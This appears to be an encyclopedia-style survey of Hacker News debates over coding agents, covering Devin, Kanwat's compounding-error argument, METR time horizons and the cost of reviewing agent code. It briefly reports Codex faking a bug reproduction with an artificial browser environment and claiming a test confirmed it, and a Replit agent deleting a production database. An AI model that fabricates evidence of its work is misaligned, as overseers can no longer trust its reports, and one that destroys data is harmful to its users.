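# Hacker News skeptics on autonomous coding and computer-use agents

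## Agent launches on Hacker News and the charge of hype

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line and little human input. Software companies and hobbyists began releasing them in 2023, and the larger launches and failures set off long arguments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and startup founders. Skeptics there argued that the launches were hype, that errors pile up over long tasks, that supervising an agent uses up the time it saves, and that an agent with access to real accounts and files is a security vulnerability. Programmers who worked with agents every day disputed all four points.

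Hacker News users submit links or questions and give points to other users' submissions. A formula divides the points by a power of the time since submission, so that new and popular items rise to the front page. Comments are ranked the same way. According to the site's FAQ, rank also depends on user flags, moderators and software that demotes overheated discussions, among other factors. Y Combinator, a firm that invests in startups, owns and funds the site and gets front-page placement for its own startups' launches, though the FAQ describes the site's team as editorially independent. Threads close to new comments after two weeks, so a thread about a product launch records only first impressions. Points show that people found a submission interesting, not that they agreed with it, and nobody polls the readers who stay silent. Threads are therefore good evidence of the arguments programmers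 made, but poor evidence of how many people believed them.

### What an agent does

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, receives the results and continues until it judges the task done. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix an invoice that prints the wrong date. The model requests a search for the code that formats dates, and the surrounding program runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model then requests an edit and a test run. The test fails on leap years, and the program returns the error message to the model. The model requests a second edit, and the test passes. The model reports that the work is finished, and the loop ends.

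This example is a coding agent, which reads and edits code and runs commands and tests. A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing, as Anthropic's Claude could from October 2024. Providers measure and bill model use in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word or part of a word. The context window is the amount of text a model can consider at once. It must hold the request, the files and the record of earlier steps, so each turn of the loop uses up some of it.

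### Auto-GPT

Skeptics who called agent launches hype began by pointing out that the companies selling agents choose which demonstrations to show. A video of one success doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Skeptics also said that "autonomous" was a sales term for software that still needed a person nearby, and that businesses were adopting agents before they had a problem for agents to solve.

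Auto-GPT, an open-source project that became popular in April 2023, was the Hacker News skeptics' first large target. The user typed in some goals, and the program repeatedly prompted one of OpenAI's GPT models for thoughts, reasoning and a next action. *Auto-GPT* (Corin, 2023) reproduces the first turn of a run with financial goals. The model's text stated that it needed to know the current state of the market before allocating a portfolio, and proposed a Google search. A "continuous mode" skipped the user's approval, and the developers warned that it might run forever.

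Users often complained that the agents ran forever. On the project's own forum, *Welcome to AutoGPT Discussions!*, a user who had tried to build an automated trading program reported that every large project ended in a bug or a loop. In 2023, Hacker News commenters described similar problems with AgentGPT, a browser-based tool of the same kind. One had tried such agents about ten times, on tasks like a table of rent-to-price ratios for the ten most populous counties in Colorado, and never got a reasonable result. Another said the agent browsed the web for ten minutes to answer trivial questions that ChatGPT would have answered at once. A third had noticed that nobody replied whenever someone asked for success stories.

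One reply in the same discussion pointed out that many users lacked access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and were running the loop on a weaker one that could hardly sustain it. Another commenter's agent had found and scraped a data source in about half an hour. The commenter could have done the job by hand in five minutes, but writing the request took only twenty seconds. An agent that is slower than a person can still save that person's time if nobody has to watch it, though in 2023 somebody usually had to.

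### Devin and the "AI software engineer"

In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, a coding agent with its own command line, code editor and browser. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described it as a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out tasks involving thousands of decisions, and said it had handled real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

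The announcement also gave a benchmark result, with Devin resolving 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, against 1.96% for the previous best system. Devin was not told which files to edit, and models that were had reached at most 4.80%. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn. The system gets the text of the issue and the project's code, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. These are fairly small repairs, and a commenter on Hacker News objected that most needed fewer than fifteen changed lines in a single file and that a solution could pass while ignoring the conventions of the surrounding code.

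Cognition had therefore published a failure rate of about six in seven on the same page as the job title. Gergely Orosz offered a commercial explanation for the gap between the two in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, a newsletter article from the same month. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, already had 1.3 million paying developers at a price that startups could hardly match. Nobody would have a reason to switch to a newcomer's assistant, so the newcomer had to promise to replace the engineer. Orosz had also looked for signs that Devin had built any part of Cognition's website and found none.

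In April 2024, the programmer behind the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs went through Cognition's Upwork demonstration video frame by frame and criticized it. The client in the video had asked for instructions for running an existing program on a rented server, but Devin wrote code instead. Some of the errors Devin fixed in the video were in files that did not exist in the client's repository, which suggested that Devin had created them. The programmer did the job in about half an hour, while timestamps in the video showed Devin's work stretching into the next day. Cognition's description of the video promised that viewers would see Devin get paid for work, but the video did not show that.

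Hacker News commenters mostly accepted the analysis and argued about its implications. Some thought speed didn't matter much, since an agent that takes a day to do an hour's job still costs far less than an engineer. Others replied that somebody has to read the agent's code, and that reading bad code can be harder than writing good code. One defender thought it unfair to judge Devin on a promotional video and ignore the early users who praised it on Twitter. This defense was weak because almost nobody else could get access to Devin to check those users' claims.

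### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Independent tests of Devin appeared after it went on general sale in December 2024. The best known is from Answer.AI, a small AI research lab. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave it 20 tasks from their own work and recorded 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results. Devin moved data from Notion to Google Sheets, built a tracker for the positions of planets from instructions sent by phone, and researched how to write a Discord bot. It also spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications to a single Railway deployment, which the hosting service does not support, and invented features that would have made this possible. On another task, a team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a working feature, gave up, and wrote it themselves in about 90 minutes.

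The team was bothered most by finding no pattern that predicted success. Tasks that resembled the early wins failed in new ways, so the team could not learn what to delegate. Their task list does hint at a pattern, since all three successes were new projects or research and none of the nine tasks on existing code clearly succeeded. But with so few successes, chance alone would produce that split about one time in seven.

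The test is limited to one small team and one version of one product. The team also relies on unusual tools, such as nbdev, a system for writing software in notebooks, and FastHTML, a web framework. Seven of the 14 failures involved one or both of these, and a model would have seen few examples of either in its training data. Without those seven tasks, the agent still succeeded at only 3 of 13, so the tools explain some, but not most, of the result.

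*Testing Devin* (2024), by an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, describes a second test with a similar result. Devin had one full success and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212. Together the two tests give 4 full successes in 30 tasks, or 13%, almost exactly the figure Cognition had published for SWE-bench. The close match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and the product had changed in the meantime, but a buyer would still have been about right to rely on the percentage and ignore the job title.

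The Liquid AI engineer nevertheless kept the subscription. In April 2025, *Thoughts on Devin after four months* advised users to expect Devin to complete 30–50% of the work and to split large functions into pieces that it could test. Answer.AI's team instead went back to tools in which the developer directs each step, such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model.

The clearest reply to the charge of hype came in the Hacker News discussion of Answer.AI's results, from one of the creators of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The developer agreed that agents were nowhere near replacing engineers, and had spoken to companies that went "all in" on them and found their code deteriorating two months later because nobody had reviewed the changes. That is a fair example of companies adopting agents before planning how to use them. But the developer also reported that OpenHands now wrote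 or co-wrote about 20% of the commits to its own code, and that agents were improving every week, which would make a test of one version a poor guide to the next.

Skeptics replied that nobody can extrapolate from a few good years, citing self-driving cars, which had looked close for a long time. One commenter who had built software on language models since 2019 thought progress was already slowing. To address the complaint about predictability, Cognition announced in May 2025 that Devin would now report how confident it was of completing a task.

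### Karpathy's decade

The comparison with self-driving cars returned in October 2025, this time from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had led Tesla's AI work. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was over-predicting, and that people who spoke of "the year of agents" should speak of the decade of agents. Fortune (2025) called the interview a sobering verdict from one of the field's most influential figures.

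Karpathy used Claude and OpenAI's Codex daily and called them extremely impressive. But his standard was an agent that a company could treat like an employee or an intern. By that standard, he said, agents "just don't work" because they could not learn continually from what people told them and were poor at operating a computer. He described his figure of ten years as an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

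The interview reached Hacker News under the title *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, where it drew 932 points and 821 comments. The top comment quoted Karpathy's "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three. This is the most serious version of the complaint about demos because it applies even to honest ones. Utkarsh Kanwat, an engineer who builds agents, had made a related case with arithmetic that July. Much of the discussion under the top comment was about whether a language model can find the night sky beautiful, so the size of the thread is a poor measure of opinion about agents.

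Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, thought the disagreement was partly about the meaning of "agent". He wrote that agents that could replace a human employee were certainly not arriving in 2025, but coding agents that run tools in a loop were already here and very good. Thomas Ptacek's essay that June had defended coding agents on similar grounds. But the definition does not settle the whole dispute, because Karpathy had also found coding agents unhelpful on nanochat, his small and unusually structured project for training a chatbot. He said they were good at boilerplate but kept misreading his code because they defaulted to the usual way of doing things. Answer.AI had much the same trouble with nbdev.

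### What happened to the forecast

Karpathy changed his judgment of coding agents after about two months. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 he concluded that Claude and Codex had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December. In February he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". He gave the example of a video analysis dashboard that he had described to an agent in plain English. The agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished program. He said this would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

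Karpathy's change of mind is an anecdote, but other people can inspect the changes a coding agent proposed to Liquid, Shopify's open-source template engine. In March 2026 Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used the agent to try to make Liquid faster. The agent ran around 120 experiments, and the resulting proposal contained 93 commits, made parsing and rendering 53% faster on the benchmark, and cut memory allocations by 61%. Hundreds of people had already worked on that code over 20 years. Willison credited much of the success to Liquid's 974 unit tests, which the agent could use after every attempt to check whether it had broken anything.

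Those who said in January 2025 that an early version predicts little were therefore right about coding agents, and sooner than most of them expected. By April 2026, Karpathy was describing a Codex model that could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base. Answer.AI's results still accurately describe Devin as it was that winter, but they are useless as a guide to the coding agents of late 2026. Later progress does not weaken the criticism of Cognition's Upwork video, because it does not change what the video showed.

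Progress has also been uneven, which Karpathy attributed in the same April post to the labs' focus on code, where tests that pass or fail give a clear training signal and businesses pay well. OpenAI's free voice mode, which ran on an older and weaker model, still got easy questions wrong. Even in programming, the gains depend on the work. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a practitioner estimated that agents' share of the coding effort had risen from 20% to about 60% in well under a year, though they sometimes still needed help and direction. Karpathy's reversal was also about programming. His estimate of a decade had been for an agent that learns on the job as an intern does, and being able to restructure a code base in an hour doesn't mean an agent can learn that way.

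## Compounding errors and the length of tasks

In July 2025, three months before Karpathy's interview, Utkarsh Kanwat argued in a post called *Why I'm Betting Against AI Agents in 2025 (Despite Building Them)* that agents fail at long tasks even when they do each step well. According to his site, *Building intelligent systems that understand and adapt*, he had been an engineer at the bank ANZ since 2023 and had previously researched medical imaging at IIT Bombay. He wrote that he had built more than a dozen agent systems, including tools that generated user interfaces, modernized old code, operated databases and managed cloud servers. He said the systems saved hours of manual work every day, but he gave no measured success rate for any of them.

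The post drew 427 points and 267 comments on Hacker News, where it first appeared under the title *I'm betting against AI agents in 2025, despite building them*. One commenter who worked a lot with language models was also betting against agents, and wrote that every large engineering organization now had a group captivated by them, with no evident goal beyond working on generative AI. Other commenters criticized Kanwat's mathematics.

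### Kanwat's formula and his remedy

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failed step makes the task fail. The chance of success is then pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent completes five steps 77% of the time, ten steps 60% of the time and twenty steps 36% of the time. Kanwat called 95% optimistic for the models of 2025. Even at 99%, which he said nobody had reached, the agent would complete twenty steps only 82% of the time.

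Kanwat wrote that production systems need at least 99.9% reliability. If that figure applies to the whole task, which is what a customer cares about, each of the twenty steps must succeed about 99.995% of the time, or fail only once in 20,000 attempts. He concluded that autonomous workflows of many steps were "mathematically impossible at production scale". He also objected to the cost of long conversations.

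His remedy was to limit agents to a few steps and check each one. His agent for cloud infrastructure carried out three to five operations that could each be verified separately. It had rollback points, and a person had to confirm before it continued. His database agent required confirmation before any destructive operation. He also estimated that the model did only about 30% of the work in a successful system and that the rest was engineering, much of it on tools that gave the model clear feedback. If a query returns 10,000 rows, for instance, the tool should report that the query succeeded, the number of rows and the first five, because the full result would fill up the context window.

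Shortening the chain does not help much by itself. At 95% success per step, a chain of three to five operations still fails 14% to 23% of the time, far above Kanwat's own limit. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the checks, which the formula does not include.

### What a verifier changes

The commenters' main objection was that agents get feedback. A coding agent that makes a mistake often sees a failed test or a compiler error and tries again, as in the example of the invoice and the leap years. Under the formula, that first mistake would fail the whole task. The formula would also give the agent that sped up Shopify's Liquid about a 0.2% chance of success, since it requires all 120 experiments to succeed at 95% each. In practice, they did not all have to succeed, because an agent can discard a bad experiment.

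Adding a verifier, meaning anything that checks a result, greatly improves the odds of success in Kanwat's example. Suppose each step still succeeds 95% of the time, and the verifier catches 90% of the errors and never rejects correct work. Out of 1,000 steps, 950 are right the first time. The verifier catches 45 of the 50 errors, and the agent retries those steps and gets about 43 right. That makes roughly 993 correct steps in 1,000, and raises success over twenty steps from 36% to 86%.

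| Setup | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 95% | 36% |
| Verifier catches 90% of errors, one retry | 99.3% | 86% |
| Same verifier, unlimited retries | 99.5% | 90% |
| Same verifier, one retry that works half the time | 97.3% | 57% |
| Verifier catches 99% of errors, unlimited retries | 99.95% | 99% |

Allowing unlimited retries instead of one raises the success rate by only four points, because retries can't fix an error that the verifier misses. To reach a 99.9% success rate over twenty steps, the verifier would have to catch about 999 of every 1,000 errors, and few test suites are that thorough. So skeptics could accept everything the commenters said about feedback and still deny that it gets an agent to Kanwat's standard.

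Skeptics also answered that retries tend to fail together, because a model that misunderstood the request the first time will probably misunderstand it again. In the table, a retry that works only half the time lowers the result from 86% to 57%. One commenter had claimed that five attempts at 80% each give more than 99.9%. That is correct if the attempts are independent and a perfect verifier picks out the good one, since the chance of all five failing is then 0.03%. If the verifier lets through one bad attempt in ten, the figure drops to about 97.5%. If "80%" means that the agent always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the other, five attempts still give 80%.

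Some experimental evidence supports a third answer, that agents get worse as the record of their work grows. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up at every turn, and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Even models that made almost no mistakes on the first turn became less accurate over later turns. Long inputs were part of the reason, but the models also made more mistakes when the record already contained their own mistakes. Kanwat's formula treats the steps as independent, so on this point it overestimates agents' reliability.

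Some results from the same experiments supported the optimists. Larger models lasted for many more turns, and although size alone did not stop earlier errors from leading to later ones, letting the model reason before it answered largely did. Sinha and colleagues also pointed out that gains in per-step accuracy compound. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% the figure is about 693, so an improvement that hardly shows on a single-step test makes the feasible task ten times longer.

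### "Mathematically impossible"

Several commenters objected to the word "mathematically". Raising 0.95 to the twentieth power does give 0.36, but whether agents succeed at 95% of steps, and whether their errors last, depends on which software is used and when. A new model could make Kanwat's remark that nobody had reached 99% false. Press coverage blurred this distinction further. Jacobs's article for the technology site TechSpot, *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, covered the post under a line that began "The math doesn't lie".

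Other commenters replied that people are not 99.9% reliable either. No programmer writes twenty flawless changes in a row, but companies still produce dependable software by using tests, code review and the ability to undo a release. This is a good argument against Kanwat's word "impossible", but not against his advice, because he had put the same controls around his agents. He and his critics actually disagreed about how many of those controls need a person.

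Commenters also noticed that Kanwat was advertising himself in the post, which he ended by saying that he regularly advised teams on such problems and giving an email address. That is a reason for caution about a dozen systems that outsiders cannot inspect, though it doesn't affect the formula. According to LeadDev's *Utkarsh Kanwat*, a conference biography, he now develops coding agents at Autonomy AI. He had written that he was betting against the way companies built agents, not against AI, so the job is not a complete reversal.

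### Measuring the length of tasks

The best evidence on how success falls with task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a collection of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent may finish a task much faster than the person did. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task, fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

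OpenAI's o3, one of the best models when Kanwat wrote, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. That supports the commenters who said that agents correct themselves, and suggests that agents were quickly getting better at it during the debate.

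But succeeding half the time is a low standard for a product, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. tdo (2025) relayed the figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few weeks after Kanwat's post, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

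The philosopher Toby Ord found a simple way to extend such figures to higher success rates. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) showed that METR's early results roughly fit a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by the time a human would need. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of T completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T). Its 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, its 99% horizon about 1/70, and its 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

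Ord's model is Kanwat's formula with minutes in place of steps, so METR's measurements can be used in Kanwat's example. If a "step" is ten minutes of human work, GPT-5's half-life of 137 minutes implies a success rate of 95% per step and 36% over twenty steps. Kanwat's guess was therefore quite accurate for the best models that summer, for steps of about that size. With one-minute steps, GPT-5 would already have exceeded the 99% that he said nobody had reached. The formula's result depends on the size of a step, which Kanwat's post never defined.

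Ord's model is too rough to extrapolate to a 99.9% success rate. It predicts that GPT-5 could reach that rate only on tasks of about twelve seconds, which would strongly support the skeptics. But even at 80%, it predicts a horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, while METR's curve gives 25. Eight runs per task are also too few to distinguish an agent that fails once in 100 attempts from one that fails once in 1,000. Ord noted that human success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. Agents that got better at repairing mistakes would show the same slower decline.

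The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Longer tasks evidently do not always contain more places to fail, because if every extra minute brought the same risk, a half-hour task would be far harder than a three-minute one.

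### From two hours to a week

Horizons grew faster after Kanwat's post than before it. AXRP's episode *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. However, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It had few very long tasks, and often had to estimate how long a person would need for them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

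For its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of a week could mean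 anything from two working days to more than two weeks.

Taking a week as 40 hours, Kanwat's twenty steps of ten minutes each would now succeed about 94% of the time under Ord's model, up from 36%. The 99.9% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. Agents are therefore much more reliable than in Kanwat's example but still far from meeting his standard, at least when they work alone and nobody checks the result.

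These figures come mostly from tasks whose results a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that METR added to test judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are roughly what one would expect from the calculation with the verifier. Without a reliable way to tell good work from bad, an agent can't tell when to retry, and developers have little to train it on.

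OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's records of its own research to estimate how often agents finish ordinary work without human help. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's agents therefore had a 50% success rate on tasks somewhere below three hours long, while METR's tasks suggested a week. The two figures are compatible because research jobs in a company often have vague goals and no automatic test, and finishing unaided is a strict standard. A buyer with similar work should still plan around the lower one. Progress was also slower. Ord's model, applied to a three-hour task, implies that the half-life at OpenAI rose from about 1.4 to 2.7 hours in seven months, which is close to METR's old rate of doubling and about half its new one.

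Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which the average doesn't show. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. A single value of p could not describe both kinds of task, even though the results come from one company in one month.

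Kanwat was right that small error rates add up over a long task, and that an agent which cannot detect its own mistakes will fail at most long tasks. He was wrong to treat the reliability of 2025 models as a limit. His ceiling of three to five operations is obsolete for programming with good tests, where agents now get through hundreds of steps. It is still sensible where checks are weak or mistakes are permanent. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database the month he wrote, and retrying a task does not undo that kind of mistake. His human confirmation gates have held up better than his arithmetic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that, in OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

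## Supervision and token costs

Every time a person steps in to help an agent, it costs that person time. Hacker News skeptics argued that this time often exceeds what the agent saves, and commenters called the work babysitting. An agent saves time only if

instructing + waiting + reviewing + repairing < doing the work by hand.

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand, an agent succeeds at it with probability p, and supervising one attempt, including checking the result, takes S minutes. Waiting counts toward S only when the programmer cannot do other work in the meantime. If the programmer discards failed attempts and does the work by hand, the average time is S + (1 − p)H, so the agent saves time only when S is less than pH. For a one-hour task, supervision must take less than 30 minutes if the agent succeeds half the time, less than six if it succeeds a tenth of the time, and less than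 an hour even if it always succeeds.

### Why review is hard

Skeptics thought reviewing was the hardest of these costs to reduce. Programmers know why they wrote each line of their own code, but reviewers have to work out the reasons from the code itself. Skipping that work only postpones it, because somebody must understand the code when it breaks. Willison (2026), in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, quoted the engineer Charity Majors, who said that enthusiasts were seeing real leaps in capability and that skeptics were right to worry about teams that ship code faster than engineers can read it.

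An agent's errors can also look convincing. Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), described asking OpenAI's Codex to find the change that introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. He then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. Checking the evidence required Luu to do part of the work himself.

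### Ptacek's defense of coding agents

The best-known reply to the skeptics is Thomas Ptacek's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), published on the blog of the hosting company Fly.io. Willison noted that it had drawn 695 Hacker News comments within two hours, and Plushcap, a site that catalogs company blog posts, later recorded 2,356 points for it.

Ptacek, who had been shipping software since the mid-1990s, argued that many skeptics were judging an outdated way of working, in which they pasted code from a chat window into an editor. Serious users, he said, ran agents that compiled and tested their own code. He thought this feedback had more or less solved hallucination in programming, such as calls to functions that do not exist. He also argued that most code in most projects is tedious, and that a model can write it without fatigue.

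On review, Ptacek answered that programmers have always been responsible for what they merge into the shared code, and that reading other people's code was already part of the job. He read the agent's code line by line, expected to spend five to ten minutes putting a change into his own style, and merged almost nothing without edits. He accepted that supervision was necessary but thought it took less work than writing the code.

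He also described programmers who start 13 tasks in the morning and come back to 13 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). They discard three and try again, send five back with comments, and merge five. At ten minutes each, the first round of review alone would take more than two hours. This saves time if each change would have taken an hour to write, but not if each would have taken ten minutes.

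### Objections to Ptacek

In the June 2025 Hacker News thread *My AI skeptic friends are all nuts*, one commenter said that reading code is more tedious than writing it, so if models are best at tedious work, they should do the reading too. Others joked about agents reviewing agents that review other agents. A supporter who claimed to have tripled their own output with models replied that reading may be harder than writing but is faster, and that speed is what matters when comparing the two.

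Another commenter had found that the model needed more guidance as a project grew, until it mainly saved time on typing and looking things up. A third suggested that a tired or distracted programmer could become a net burden on a team by failing to check the model's output. Ptacek's argument about responsibility settles who is to blame for a bad merge, but it doesn't make such a reviewer more attentive.

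In *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, the blogger Ludic objected that Ptacek had dismissed all experience more than six months old, although enthusiasts had sounded just as certain six months earlier. Ludic also asked why Ptacek's essay relied on an unnamed friend who felt that colleagues without AI were standing still. A public demonstration would have been more convincing, since people can honestly misjudge their own productivity. One of Ludic's acquaintances had watched an agent spend five hours failing to fix errors in unit tests. Ludic accepted that the tools were useful for much tedious work, so the two writers disagreed more about how much time the tools saved than about whether they were useful.

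### One user's change of mind about Devin

In *Testing Devin*, a Liquid AI engineer reported one full success and one partial success in ten tasks with Devin in December 2024. The partial success was a new connection to a language model. Halfway through, the engineer thought of a better design, found it too much trouble to explain to Devin, and finished the job by hand. Most of the other tasks failed even after rounds of corrections. With one full success in ten, Devin would have saved time on one-hour tasks only if supervising each attempt took less than six minutes.

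By April 2025, the same engineer considered Devin worth $500 a month even for personal projects. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* attributes this partly to smaller tasks and lower expectations, and partly to running several copies at once. The engineer would start two or three copies on different approaches to a feature, compare the results, and choose one. Devin also worked while the engineer was away from the computer, so waiting for it no longer took up the engineer's time.

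The engineer compared Devin to three to five interns, with a limit of about five because a person still had to finish each piece of work. But Devin was expected to leave 50–70% of each task unfinished. If the engineer must do that part, total output can rise by at most a factor of 1.4 to 2, because running more copies reduces the waiting but not the human share of each task.

### METR's trial

The skeptics' best evidence on time savings came in July 2025 from a randomized trial by METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, although the developers had expected them to take 24% less time and afterwards still believed they had taken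 20% less.

This result supported Ludic's point about self-deception. It also weakened Ptacek's complaint about outdated experience, because the trial used tools from February to June 2025 and his essay appeared that June. But the trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper that proposes a method for AI-assisted programming, the developers averaged five years of experience with the projects and mainly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. People who know the code that well can do the work quickly by hand and notice more to correct, which makes the inequality hard to satisfy, so the result is weak evidence about a programmer starting something new.

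METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because developers were avoiding the part of the experiment that required working without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

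A METR survey published in May 2026 found a median self-reported speedup of three times, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of the work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore out of date, but nobody has measured the current effect well, and self-reports are still a poor substitute for measurement.

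### Who reviews the extra code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues, used company records to study 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company where agents wrote most of the code. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, output per active developer had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same months gave a more cautious estimate of a 46% gain from AI. Pull requests also grew larger, so developers had not simply split up their work.

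The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People did more reviews in total, but the company closed most of the gap by moving review to automated tools, which went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Given the growth in volume, this implies that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

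The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against the prediction that unread code would quickly cause trouble. However, He and colleagues could not measure outages or how hard the code would be to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less reassuring data from the analytics firm Faros AI. Across 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

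The company in He and colleagues' study was also close to a best case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but the estimate for older repositories was 12% and not statistically significant. The result for older repositories fits METR's finding about developers working on mature code.

Other programmers report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said that more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. Interviews suggested that teams adopt AI review because they are already overloaded.

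AI coding tools also increase the amount of code more than the amount of software released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. The number of commits, or saved code changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan's summary, developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not increase.

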